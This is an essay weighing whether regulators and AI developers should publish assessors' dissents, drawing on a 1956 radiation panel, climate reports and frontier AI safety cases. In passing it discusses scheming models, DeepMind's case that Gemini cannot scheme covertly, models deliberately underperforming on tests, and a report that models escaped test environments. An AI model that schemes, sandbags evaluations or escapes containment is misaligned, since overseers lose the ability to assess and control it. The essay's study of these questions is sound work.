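# Does publishing disagreement among safety assessors strengthen or weaken AI regulation?

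## What safety assessors disagree about and how it becomes public

Governments and companies rely on experts to judge whether a reactor, a drug or an AI model is safe enough to use, and the experts often disagree. Some institutions make the disagreement public by printing a minority view next to the official one or by debating it in an open meeting. Others settle it in private and announce a single finding. Regulators of nuclear power and medicine have faced this choice for decades. Companies, governments and outside evaluators have not yet settled who should judge what in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), or how much of the judging the public should see.

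### Who assesses safety, and what they write

A safety assessor is a person or body that judges whether a system is safe enough, and may work for the developer, the regulator or a third party. AI developers do much of the assessment themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, sets out how the company assesses the catastrophic risks of its models under California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act. Regulators have more influence where the law lets them refuse a licence, as it does with nuclear reactors. Third parties usually depend on the developer's cooperation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was able to study the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* because the four companies took part.

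In older industries, these assessors work with a document called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. The developer writes it, somebody else reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides, though sometimes a regulator both reviews and decides. It has to state its objectives, arguments, evidence and the conditions under which the argument holds, and the reader should presume the system unsafe until persuaded otherwise. Safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics complained that following design rules did not make companies look hard for hazards. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, value them partly as a means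 of "wider challenge" before, say, an airliner enters service. Other engineers think they give false comfort, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence either way. AI developers are some distance from the aviation standard. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called safety cases "an aspirational north star".

Google DeepMind has published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind claims that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. It argues that a scheming model inside a company would need both the stealth of a very skilled human saboteur and a grasp of its own situation to cause such harm, and that Gemini does not have both. The evidence is a set of tests on stand-in tasks.

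A defeater is a specific doubt that, if it holds, undermines a claim in a safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by six outside reviewers, describes one based on ordinary corporate accidents. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code and lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of errant orders. In 2024 a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. Nobody was hiding anything in either case. If a single accepted change can do that much damage under normal oversight, a misaligned model may not need exceptional stealth to cause harm, and tests showing that it lacks stealth are weaker evidence of safety than they seemed.

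Defeaters are easy to confuse with dissent. A dissent is an assessor's recorded judgement that the official conclusion, or a step towards it, is wrong. An assessor can list a dozen defeaters and still sign the conclusion. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind case, includes a table of defeaters, some of them still open. It warns that an open defeater shows where more evidence or argument is needed and should not count as proof that the case will fail. One entry, that working with AI agents may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways, carries the comment that no further evidence would resolve it. A company could publish such a table and reveal plenty of doubt without revealing that anyone disagreed. An assessor dissents when they conclude that a doubt is serious enough to reject a step. METR did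 so in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, where it wrote that Anthropic had not adequately supported its finding of "very low" risk.

### Readings, numbers and tolerances

One experiment shows what assessors can disagree about. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them had the internet, and about half also had the leading AI models of mid-2025 with the safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

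Two assessors assessing that trial could write any of the following pairs of sentences. The sentences are invented but use the trial's real figures.

| They differ on | Assessor A writes | Assessor B writes |
|---|---|---|
| The reading of the evidence | The trial found no benefit from AI: 5.2% finished with it and 6.6% without. | Nine finishers are too few to tell. People with AI got further at 21 of 22 steps. |
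| The number | Access to this model raises the yearly chance of a biological attack by a tenth. | Access to this model doubles it. |
| The acceptable risk | A 1.4-fold benefit to novices is tolerable, given what the model does for medicine. | No benefit to novices is tolerable when the harm could be a pandemic. |

The paper supports both readings. Assessor A quotes the outcome that Hong and colleagues registered in advance. Assessor B can cite their later analysis, in which they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI hurts) to 2.62 (AI helps a lot). B could also cite *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a computer-based study from the same month in which access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. A would reply that answering questions on a screen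 is different from working with cell cultures. This sort of disagreement is the easiest to resolve, because both assessors can describe the trial that would change their minds, namely the same one with more people and newer models.

Disagreements about numbers are harder to settle. Suppose A and B accept the 1.4 figure. To estimate the yearly chance of an attack, they also need to know how many people would try, how many of those a little extra skill would make capable, and what would stop them. The trial measured none of that. The same gap exists in other fields of AI risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses experts' estimates because no objectively verifiable data connect a benchmark score to a change in real-world risk.

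The usual remedy is expert elicitation, a formal procedure for collecting experts' probability estimates and recording how far they differ. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) showed cybersecurity specialists a series of hacking exercises of increasing difficulty. For each exercise, they asked how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware if that exercise were the hardest its AI model could solve. The specialists started from a figure of 25% for a group with no AI. They put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model able to solve the whole set. Each specialist estimated alone, saw the others' figures, discussed them and then revised. The discussion was meant to clear up ambiguity and share evidence, with no pressure to converge, and opinions stayed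 far apart. The pilot was small, with seven people answering every question, and Murray and colleagues dropped two people's answers after learning that they had misread the question. Some of the apparent disagreement about risk may therefore come from different readings of the question, and a reader who sees only the final average cannot tell. Murray and colleagues published every estimate anonymously in an appendix.

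Small differences also grow as they pass through a safety case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worked through a fragment of a cyber safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole, an assessor needs about 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993 multiplied by itself seven times is roughly 0.95. By the same arithmetic an assessor who is 99% sure of each part ends at 93%, and one who is 95% sure of each ends at 70%. Those two would sound almost alike going through the case line by line, and could still vote differently at the end. (The calculation treats the parts as independent. Where several arguments separately support the same claim, the picture may be kinder.)

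Assessors also disagree about how much risk is acceptable, which no trial can settle. The définition of a safety case includes the words "safe enough", and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies methods from older safety-critical industries to AI, uses "acceptably safe". Neither phrase specifies who decides what is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative limit of a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. DeepMind has written that whether a harm counts as severe is "the purview of society". That view is defensible, but it left the outside reviewers of the Gemini case without a threshold to test against, so they set their own: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

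The reviewers' threshold for a severe accident is a choice about values, but it can decide whether a technical objection holds. They cite two accidents against DeepMind's claim, and only CrowdStrike, with an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in Britain alone, counts as severe by their own standard. Knight Capital's loss of $460 million falls well short. A lower threshold would include both accidents, and a much higher one would exclude both.

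The distinction matters when disagreements are published because assessors have more expertise on some questions than on others. A biologist has special authority on what a trial shows and some on the odds of an attack, but little more than any other citizen on whether society should accept that risk in exchange for better medicine. An assessor who writes only "I do not think this is safe enough" could be disagreeing on any of these three questions, and the public, the courts and the developer would each want to know which.

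### From silence to the front page

A disagreement may leave no record if an assessor keeps quiet or objects in a meeting where nobody takes minutes. Fear is one reason assessors keep quiet. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote to its oversight bodies that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and were guessing at the rules for working with outside assessors. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked the company to write those rules down. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes OpenAI as saying that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The letter is evidence of what its signatories fear, but nobody has measured how many people have stopped speaking up.

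The next step up is an internal record. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines call for one, according to the Chinese journalist 卜淑情 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Under these guidelines, a colleague from outside the training team writes a dissent to each safety case, which looks for holes and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, any one of whom can veto the training run. All of this can happen without outsiders knowing, but internal records sometimes surface later. During the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee testified that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that follows OpenAI's restructuring, cites this as limited evidence that the nonprofit charged with overseeing OpenAI's safety decisions is trying to do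 that job.

When disagreement is published after the decision, outsiders can learn from it but can no longer affect the outcome. For example, METR's external review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 came out in March 2026, a month after the version it examined. When disagreement is published with the decision, as when a court prints a dissenting opinion with its judgment, readers see the finding and the objection together, so the institution has to have its answer ready. In an open hearing, the public watches the argument before the institution has taken a position, as happens when outside experts advising the US drug regulator debate and vote.

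Redaction complicates every form of release, since readers may learn very little from a published dissent if its key paragraph is missing. METR's report on the four companies deals with this by stating near the top that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

A leak can reach as many people as a hearing, but the people responsible for the decision don't choose its timing or contents. In September 2026 The New York Times described emails in which two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives had told them that testing needed to move quickly to keep the release on schedule, according to The Straits Times' version of the story, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). By then models had already escaped their test environments,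 and the public learned of the warning months late. Leaks can also hurt people who share the leaker's concern. Korbak and colleagues deny being the source of a press story about AI designs that are harder to monitor, and complain that it undermined their efforts to get companies to limit such designs. An institution that keeps an internal record of disagreement but publishes nothing therefore risks a leak.

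### What "stronger" regulation could mean

Whether any of these practices strengthens regulation depends on what a person hopes regulation will do. There are at least five things to measure:

- Better decisions. The regulator approves fewer unsafe systems and turns away fewer safe ones, judged by what later happens.
- Survival in court. When a company or a campaign group sues, the judge lets the rule or decision stand.
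- Public trust. People believe the regulator's findings and act on them. Trust can be high when the regulator has not earned it, so this measure can move separately from the quality of decisions.
- Resistance to pressure. A company or a politician who wants a different finding has trouble getting it, or at least cannot get it unnoticed.
- Timeliness. The decision arrives while it can still change what happens.

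A way of handling disagreement can help regulation in one respect and harm it in another. The outside review of the Gemini safety case improved the reasoning available to anyone deciding about such models, but it took six people about a day a week for three months, and they still could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in its decision to deploy. A regulator that waited for a review like that before every release would make better decisions but take longer to make them. OpenAI's internal dissents are much quicker and may well be franker, since the writer doesn't have to worry about headlines. They can do little for public trust because the public does not see them, and they protect against commercial pressure only to the extent that a senior leader is willing to use the veto.

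Publishing a dissent alongside a decision makes it harder for a minister to pressure the regulator in private. In court, the dissent may help the regulator as proof that it heard the objection and answered it, or it may hurt by letting opposing lawyers quote the regulator's own expert against the decision. Two people could agree on all of these effects and still disagree about whether publication strengthened the regulator, if one is counting lawsuits won and the other is counting bad approvals avoided.

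## The case for publishing disagreement

People who want assessors' disagreements published mostly expect it to improve decisions, though they also expect it to protect trust and make staff harder to pressure. They object that a single finding leaves out information. Dang (2023) argues in *Minority Reports* that a group of scientists without a consensus should publish the minority's view alongside the majority's. A majority report alone gives readers the winning conclusion but hides the reasons and evidence behind it, which may conflict. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues have made a similar criticism of climate assessments.

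Suppose a panel votes seven to two that a reactor is safe enough. The two might doubt a pump test, in which case the regulator can order another one. Or they might accept every test but think the remaining risk is too high for a site near a city, in which case another test would waste money. The regulator needs to know which, and can't work it out from the vote.

### The radiation panel of 1956

In the mid-1950s, when the public was worried about fallout from atomic tests, the US National Academy of Sciences set up a panel of geneticists to advise on how much radiation people should receive. The panel recommended that Americans average no more than 10 roentgens (a unit of exposure) from man-made sources by age 30. It also said that any dose, however small, could cause some harmful mutations, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission had assumed that doses below some threshold were safe.

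The philosopher John Beatty's *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006) uses a panel setting the maximum acceptable dose of radiation to examine why scientists who disagree would present a position as "jointly accepted", meaning that it stands as the group's view whatever each of them thinks. Beatty treats consensus and accurate reporting of disagreement as competing virtues, so he isn't simply an advocate of publication, but the motives he suggests for hiding disagreement are unflattering. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Masking Expert Disagreement* quotes him at length. Experts may think a united front is good for the public, as parents do with children. They may also fear that open argument will make people doubt their competence. Experts with a good track record can point to it while they argue, but for those without one, Beatty writes, "downplaying their current disagreements might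 be crucial to gaining the public's confidence". Human radiation genetics had little track record in 1956, and frontier AI evaluation is in much the same position now.

The panel's technical report, printed in the journal *Science*, gave the estimates of six members. Each had calculated how many mutant genes would pass to the next generation if every American received 10 roentgens. Their best guesses clustered around 5 million, and they thought the truth could be about ten times lower or higher. Edward Calabrese (2017) reports in *LNTgate*, using the panel's archives, that nine members had sent in estimates. James Crow, the geneticist assigned to tabulate them, left out three, which were the lowest by Calabrese's analysis. The uncertainty in the other six was about 750-fold, but the published version implied 100-fold. Crow had warned the chairman that with limits so wide, readers would "not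 have any confidence in them at all". Calabrese says in *Cancer risk assessment foundation unraveling* that other members also believed sharing the estimates would undercut their recommendation.

Calabrese is a partisan source. He has spent years attacking the radiation standard that grew out of the panel's advice, and has had research funding from the ExxonMobil Foundation and the US Air Force, though not for this article. He calls the omissions misconduct, but the editors of *Science* told him that many of his examples concerned scientific quality rather than integrity, as he recounts in *Calabrese details reasons he is not satisfied with Science Magazine's "final" answer*. The affair also doesn't show that today's standard is wrong, since that standard rests mainly on studies of people exposed to radiation.

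The panel also disclosed more than his account suggests. It told readers that the dose needed to double the natural mutation rate might be anywhere from 5 to 150 roentgens, and that some geneticists did not find the 5 million figure very meaningful. *Of Epistemes and Insects* (2026) relates Crow's later account that the main dispute was over whether to measure harm by its effect on Darwinian fitness, which many members thought misleading. The published report described more than one way of counting the damage. So the panel was fairly open about its disagreement over method and much less open about its numbers. Oddly, it also told readers that an estimate given as a range was "all the more dependable" because it was not presented as exact.

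The missing numbers mattered because the panel was not making the decision. Its members wrote that a more representative group would have to weigh genetic harm against defence, nuclear power and other considerations. That group needed the low estimates as much as the high ones. If the true harm was near the bottom of the range, strict limits on medical X-rays could have done more harm through missed diagnoses than they prevented by reducing mutations.

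### When the front breaks

The Academy also issued a "Report to the Public", which went to every public library in the country. A press release promised "the carefully-considered judgement of more than 100 leading scientists". *Ethical Issues in the US 1956 National Academy of Sciences BEAR I* (Calabrese and Giordano, 2022) reports that the geneticists had never seen their part of it. Writers from *Scientific American* drafted the text, and the panel's chairman, the mathematician Warren Weaver, approved it hurriedly so it could come out the same day as a British report.

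An Academy official copied passages from its earlier report into the draft of a new one, and in February 1960 four members complained in private letters. One sentence said that mutations with observable effects were believed to be "universally harmful". Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on radiation and mutation, called that an "unpardonable overstatement". The Academy corrected the new draft but not the earlier report. When Calabrese and Giordano came across the letters in 2022, they called on the Academy to retract the earlier report.

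People who discover a hidden disagreement tend to guess at a motive for hiding it. The Overcoming Bias post asks whether readers may infer that silent experts have a poor record, know less than they pretend or think of the public as children. Calabrese and Giordano suggest the motive was money, because Weaver, an officer of the Rockefeller Foundation, had told the panel he would fight for a substantial sum for genetics if they ended up with a good case. They admit they are speculating about whether this kept anyone quiet. The panel would have been easier to defend against that suspicion if it had published its arguments at the time.

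The case is weak evidence, though, that a false show of agreement damages trust more than open disagreement does. Nobody measured how the revelations affected public trust. The panel's disagreement also stayed hidden for about sixty years, during which federal regulators adopted its approach, so by Crow's standards the concealment worked. By the time it was exposed, everyone on the panel was dead, and the Academy's current leaders had to answer for it. The more useful lesson may be that the people who gain from hiding a disagreement often don't face the consequences when it comes out, so they have little reason to weigh the harm properly.

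The case better supports the claim that open dissent makes it harder to overrule people without giving reasons. Crow had a clerical job and, Calabrese says, no authority to drop anyone's figures. If the three geneticists had been entitled to print their figures, Crow would have had to explain what was wrong with those figures. The same reasoning applies to a regulator's staff, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a formal procedure for staff objections. A manager can still overrule an objector, but outsiders can judge whether the reason is good.

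Private objection also worked in 1960. But Muller could threaten to leave the committee if it kept publishing things in his name without his approval, and losing a Nobel laureate would have mattered to the Academy. A junior assessor at an AI company has no such leverage and would gain more from a right to publish.

### Finding the disputed step

Outsiders can also check a dispute if they can see where it is. The safety case fragment that Barrett and colleagues worked through shows how much this depends on the way an institution publishes the dispute. The fragment supports the claim that if somebody used AI to mount a new kind of cyberattack, the developer would find out and take the model offline within seven days. That allows one day to detect the attack, five to update the safety case and one to switch the model off. Each step needs evidence and a supporting assumption, and a further assumption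 ties the steps together, for a total of seven components.

If the seven are independent, an assessor who is about 99.3% sure of each is 95% sure of the whole. A second, invented assessor is 97% sure of each, a difference of about two percentage points, but only about 81% sure of the whole (0.97⁷ ≈ 0.81). The third assessor in this table, also invented, agrees with the first on everything except whether the developer would detect the attack within a day.

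| Who | Confidence in the components | Overall confidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor | 99.3% in each | 95% | 5% |
| Second assessor | 97% in each | 81% | 19% |
| Average of the first two | | 88% | 12% |
| Third assessor | 99.3% in six, 84% in detection | 81% | 19% |

A reader who sees only the first assessor's figure does not learn that an equally qualified assessor has nearly four times as much doubt. The average is not much better, because neither assessor believes it. If the company required 85% to deploy, the average would pass, although one of the two assessors would have refused. If it required 90%, the average would fail, although one would have approved.

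Even publishing both totals doesn't show where the assessors disagree. The second and third assessors both arrive at 81%, but the second is slightly more pessimistic on every point, while the third has one large objection. Only the third gives outsiders something specific to investigate. Firms that investigate break-ins have records of how long attackers went unnoticed, so they could say whether one day is realistic, but they have no way to check a bare figure of 88%.

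The components may not be independent either. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same team and budget might serve all three steps, so the steps could fail together. At 97% for each component, the overall figure could be as low as 79% if no two failures coincide, or as high as 97% if they always do. Two assessors could therefore agree on all seven numbers and still be 18 points apart on the overall figure. A reader would need their reasoning as well as their numbers to understand the gap.

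Barrett and colleagues want outsiders involved because developers who write their own safety cases are arguing for a conclusion they want to reach. They compare the developer to a defence lawyer, who needs a prosecutor on the other side. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. One of the people involved attributed the finding partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. The reviewers needed access to the safety case to find the flaw, and a public audience would not have helped them, so the example supports outside challenge more directly than it supports publication.

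Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further in *Declare and Justify*. They want regulators to require AI developers to publish the assumptions behind their safety tests and justify each one. Suppose a developer tests a model on some hacking exercises, the model fails, and the developer concludes that it could not carry out a serious attack. That conclusion follows only if the developer has thought of all the relevant kinds of attack, if any model capable of one would have passed the exercises, and if the testers got the model to perform as well as it can.

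Barnett and Thiergart think that developers may be able to justify these assumptions when the risk comes from human criminals, since testers can learn what criminals know and give themselves better access to the model than criminals have. They see no way yet to justify them for a model acting on its own, which might find a route no human would think of or underperform on purpose. Predictions about future models need further assumptions. One is that warning signs will appear early enough for someone to stop, which Barnett and Thiergart say nobody can robustly justify.

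Under their proposal, outside experts would review the justifications, and the developer would publish them except where that would give attackers ideas. Development would stop if the justifications were inadequate. They believe some of the assumptions cannot currently be justified, so applying the rule strictly would immediately halt much frontier development. A regulator could adopt the disclosure requirement without the requirement to stop development.

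A list of assumptions would let a dissenter name the assumption they reject, which is much more useful to an outsider than general unease. Like a table of defeaters, though, the list does not itself record dissent. Barnett and Thiergart do not say what a regulator should do if the outside experts disagree.

### Whether readers can use it and dissenters mean it

These arguments assume that readers can use a published disagreement. A regulator with nine estimates and the reasons for each probably can. A newspaper reader who learns that the geneticists' uncertainty was 750-fold may decide, as Crow feared, that the geneticists know nothing. An earlier abstract of *Minority Reports* makes the opposite claim, that reporting only the majority's view may confuse the public further. Both are guesses about how people react, and experiments can test them.

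The case for publishing disagreement also assumes that dissenters mean what they write. Dang considers the worries that minority reports would split groups, give fringe views a platform or come under the control of elites. Boaz Miller's *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (2021) gives three signs that dissent deserves less respect: it came about through a politically illegitimate process, it unjustly imposes the risk of error on people, or it demands a standard of evidence outside the accepted range. Objections to a safety rule might show all three signs if an AI company paid for them and insisted on proof of a catastrophe before accepting the rule.

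Assessors can honestly write a dissent they don't believe if dissenting is their assigned role. OpenAI's guidelines call for a colleague to write a dissent to every safety case, and Barrett and colleagues recommend challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws. Assigning the role means nobody needs courage to object. But readers would have to judge a required dissent entirely on its arguments, because its existence isn't evidence of a problem, as it would be if an assessor had volunteered it against an employer's wishes.

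## The case for a single agreed finding

People who want a regulator to announce a single finding usually accept that experts disagree. They think the regulator should hear every objection in private, settle on a conclusion and then defend it. The idea has support among scientists whose work informs policy. Hoppe and Rödder (2019), in *Speaking with one voice for climate science*, surveyed 138 researchers in Germany about the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments and tries to speak with one voice. Half supported that policy and 27% opposed it. Support was stronger among researchers in traditional climate sciences, such as meteorology and oceanography, than among economists and social scientists.

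The simplest reason for a single finding is that a regulator must either license a reactor or refuse to, and companies need to know which rule to follow. But courts also have to decide, and they often publish dissents alongside their rulings. De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, list this among the arguments against insisting on consensus, since a judgment has authority even when it isn't unanimous. Anyone who wants dissent kept private therefore has to show that publishing it does some harm.

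### Delay and false balance

Naomi Oreskes, Michael Oppenheimer and Dale Jamieson studied how scientists behave when they write official assessments. They report in Scientific American's *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change* that many feared officials would mistake differences of opinion for ignorance and use them as an excuse to do nothing. Others feared that even officials who wanted to act would find it hard without a clear message. Economists have a similar worry about trade. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, quotes the economist Dani Rodrik, who says his colleagues disagree freely in seminars but drop the caveats in public to avoid giving "ammunition to the barbarians".

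Suppose a regulator proposes requiring AI developers to test new models for their ability to help make biological weapons. Eight of its nine assessors support the rule, and the ninth writes that the evidence of danger is too weak. A company that dislikes the rule can quote the ninth assessor to judges, legislators and reporters, and ask for another study first. If its models stay on sale in the meantime, the company avoids the rule for as long as the delay lasts, even if it eventually loses the argument. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, notes that companies may introduce uncertainty into debates about their own products to paralyse policy, and a dissent from the regulator's own panel would serve them better than a report from an expert they had hired.

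Delay helps whoever prefers the status quo, which isn't always the company being regulated. A new drug stays off the market until the regulator approves it, so a published dissent is more useful to people who want the drug stopped. AI developers generally don't need a licence to release a model, so delay is a more serious worry for AI rules than for drug approvals.

Reporting a single agreed finding has its own dangers. If a body rests its authority on consensus, a critic can attack it just by finding a dissenter, as De Pryck and Hulme point out. Oreskes and her co-authors, who report the scientists' fears in Scientific American, don't think assessments should aim for consensus. In their example, most experts put an answer between 1 and 10, while a few think it could be as high as 100. Everyone can agree on at least 1 to 10, so the group reports that range and leaves out 100. They found that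 assessments tended to underestimate threats partly for this reason. Scientists who hide their disagreement to get governments to act may therefore weaken the case for action.

Publishing disagreement can also mislead people about how many experts are on each side. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider, whom Hoppe and Rödder quote, complained that the media tried to balance a 500-scientist assessment with "a few outlier Ph.D.s". If a panel splits 19 to 1 and a reporter quotes one member from each side, readers may assume the experts are evenly divided. The regulator can publish the vote count with the dissent, but it can't make reporters include the count in their stories.

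Hoppe and Rödder also mention a bolder defence of the IPCC, that leaving out extreme opinions is like excluding outliers from a dataset. The comparison works badly because experts, unlike a broken thermometer, can explain an odd result. The three geneticists whose 1956 estimates James Crow left out may have had a better method than the other six.

### Stephen John's case against transparency

A dissent could also mislead readers without any influence from a company or careless reporter. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), the philosopher Stephen John argues that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent.

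John argues that people who believe an expert body assume that claims meeting scientific standards deserve belief, and that the body works well enough for its claims to meet those standards. People who distrust climate science usually accept the first assumption and doubt the second. But John thinks most people judge the second using a mistaken picture of good science. They may think, for instance, that a good scientist never clings to a theory, although a new theory sometimes needs stubborn supporters until somebody has gathered the evidence. If they see scientists at work, they may therefore reject a sound result.

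John's example is "Climategate", the 2009 release of climate scientists' private emails. In one, a scientist asked why he should hand over data to someone who wanted to find something wrong with it. The emails looked terrible, although according to Moore, closer inspection turned up nothing like corruption or fraud.

On John's view, then, a spokesperson who privately disagrees with a group's finding can properly announce it, because the public needs to know that the finding met the group's standards, and the spokesperson's own opinion doesn't change that. John also lets experts smooth over uncertainty, or even give falsely precise figures, if this brings people to a true belief. He calls this "well-leading", the benevolent counterpart of misleading. Figdor retells John's example of a shepherd who sees one wolf and shouts that a pack is attacking, so that the townsfolk will come and save the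 sheep. But John rules out "wishful speaking", asserting poorly established claims to serve some other end, so he would not excuse a regulator that exaggerated a risk to get its rule passed.

Figdor replies that the shepherd manipulates the townsfolk just as a wishful speaker would, and that his good intentions don't make the manipulation more respectful. Moore makes the more practical objection that experts can't tell an audience they are well-leading it, so the method depends on nobody finding out. It also works only on people who already trust the experts, and John himself accepts that it can backfire. An AI evaluator without much of a track record has little of that trust. Figdor thinks institutions in this position need openness to earn the deference that older ones could take for granted.

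Moore also says that John overlooks how people judge experts in practice. Most rely on others, such as a parliamentary committee, a newspaper or a campaign group. A committee can spend months learning how to read a dissent, which an ordinary voter would not do. Outsiders may also improve the science, as AIDS activists tried to do by challenging how researchers ran clinical trials.

Experts' impressions are poor evidence of how readers react to disagreement, and experiments on members of the public are a better guide. In *The views of scientific experts on how the public conceptualize uncertainty*, Frewer, Hunt and colleagues (2003) found that many scientists believed the public couldn't grasp uncertainty and would become more distrustful if told about it. But *The (mis)understanding of scientific uncertainty* describes experts' ideas about the public as "folk theories" put together from scraps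 of information. Moore recalls a 1961 survey in which about 90% of doctors preferred not to tell patients they had cancer, partly because of an unsubstantiated fear of suicide.

### Candour

Private discussion may also produce better findings, because assessors can speak freely. The US National Academy of Sciences, which had convened the 1956 radiation panel, made this case after a federal appeals court ruled in early 1997 that its committees had to obey a law requiring most advisory meetings to be public. The Academy asked Congress for relief, and Congress granted it that December.

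GAO's *Federal Research* (1998), a report by Congress's audit office, sets out the Academy's reasons. Officials there believed that open deliberations would stifle criticism, make members harder to recruit and expose committees to political pressure. They also thought that if drafts were public, the first would leave the lasting impression, whatever the committee changed later. This last worry is serious for safety assessors, because an opponent could go on quoting an assessor's first draft for years, even if she was right to revise it after seeing new data.

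GAO interviewed 12 current and former committee members, and 11 wanted the Academy to keep the power to close deliberations. But only three said they would probably refuse to serve without it. Six said it would depend on the topic, and two would serve regardless. One didn't answer that question directly but said that closed sessions encourage members to be more candid. Comparing what members say in open and closed meetings would give stronger evidence than the opinions of a dozen people.

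However, in *White House Report Survives Release Without An Embargo*, from NASW, the American association of science writers, a participant in a US radiation committee that worked entirely in the open says they expected candour to suffer but found that it rarely did. Colleagues might still have kept things to themselves without the participant noticing.

Scrutiny may change what assessors do as well as what they say. Moore cites the economist Andrea Prat's example of pension funds that ask their investment managers to explain their strategy. These managers do worse than managers whom clients judge only on returns, because they choose whatever looks sensible to the client. An AI assessor with a public audience might likewise choose a familiar test over a more revealing one. However, clients can check a fund's returns every year, while a regulator can't wait for a catastrophe to find out whether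 its assessors were right. As Moore says of sea-level rise, outsiders have little to judge except the reasoning when results come too late to be useful.

American law gives government staff some of the privacy the Academy wanted. In *United States Fish and Wildlife Service et al. v. Sierra Club, Inc* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court considered draft opinions in which staff at two wildlife agencies had concluded that a proposed rule on industrial cooling water would probably jeopardise protected species. Their superiors shelved the drafts. The Environmental Protection Agency later revised the rule substantially, and the wildlife agencies approved the new version. By seven votes to two, the Court let the agencies withhold the drafts. It relied on "the obvious realization" that officials won't be candid if any remark might become front-page news. But it said this protection does not extend to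 final decisions and the reasons for them.

Candour is therefore a better reason for keeping drafts and discussions private than for hiding a finished dissent, which an assessor can write after the discussion ends, knowing that the public will read it. The two justices who disagreed in the wildlife case wrote their dissent this way, and the Court published it with the majority's opinion. Signing a dissent is easier for justices, though, because they have their jobs for life.

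### When the developer can stop publishing

A company that wants to sell a drug has to show the regulator its evidence, but Google DeepMind published its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro by choice. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, written by the outside reviewers of that case, acknowledges that a developer criticised for publishing may not do so again. Outsiders would then lose the developer's argument and evidence as well as the dissent. The incentive is also perverse, because the reviewers thought DeepMind had been unusually explicit about its reasoning, and a rival that published no safety case would have given them nothing to criticise.

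The reviewers published anyway, and they want developers to make disclosure standard practice. They tried to reduce the impact of their criticism by letting DeepMind comment on a draft and noting that the gaps they found were common across the field. When evidence must stay confidential, they suggest that the developer say it exists, explain its role in the argument and, if possible, show it to trusted reviewers. A law could also require publication, but developers might then write vaguer safety cases that are harder to criticize.

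### Keeping a record without publishing it

Most people who defend private deliberation still want the record of it kept. The 1997 law that lets the Academy meet in private also bars federal agencies from using its advice unless the public can see minutes of the closed meetings and the names of the outside reviewers. Committee members have to address each reviewer's criticism without knowing who made it. The wildlife agencies also kept their drafts, and the Supreme Court had to decide only whether outsiders could read them.

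An unpublished record of disagreement can serve some of the same purposes as a published one. After an accident, an investigator can use it to find out whether anyone gave a warning and how managers responded. Edward Calabrese could reconstruct the dispute over the 1956 estimates, and others could check his account and Crow's, because the panel's papers had survived.

The compromise is harder to accept for people who care most about candour, because a confidential file encourages frankness only while assessors expect it to stay confidential. The Climategate scientists wrote their emails for one another, and after a leak like that, an assessor might raise serious doubts by phone instead. Taken far enough, the argument for candour would favour writing nothing down, though neither the Academy nor the Supreme Court goes that far.

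### Four questions of fact

Much of the dispute is about what happens when an institution publishes dissent, and evidence could settle at least some of it.

| Question | Finding that favours publishing dissent | Finding that favours a single agreed finding |
|---|---|---|
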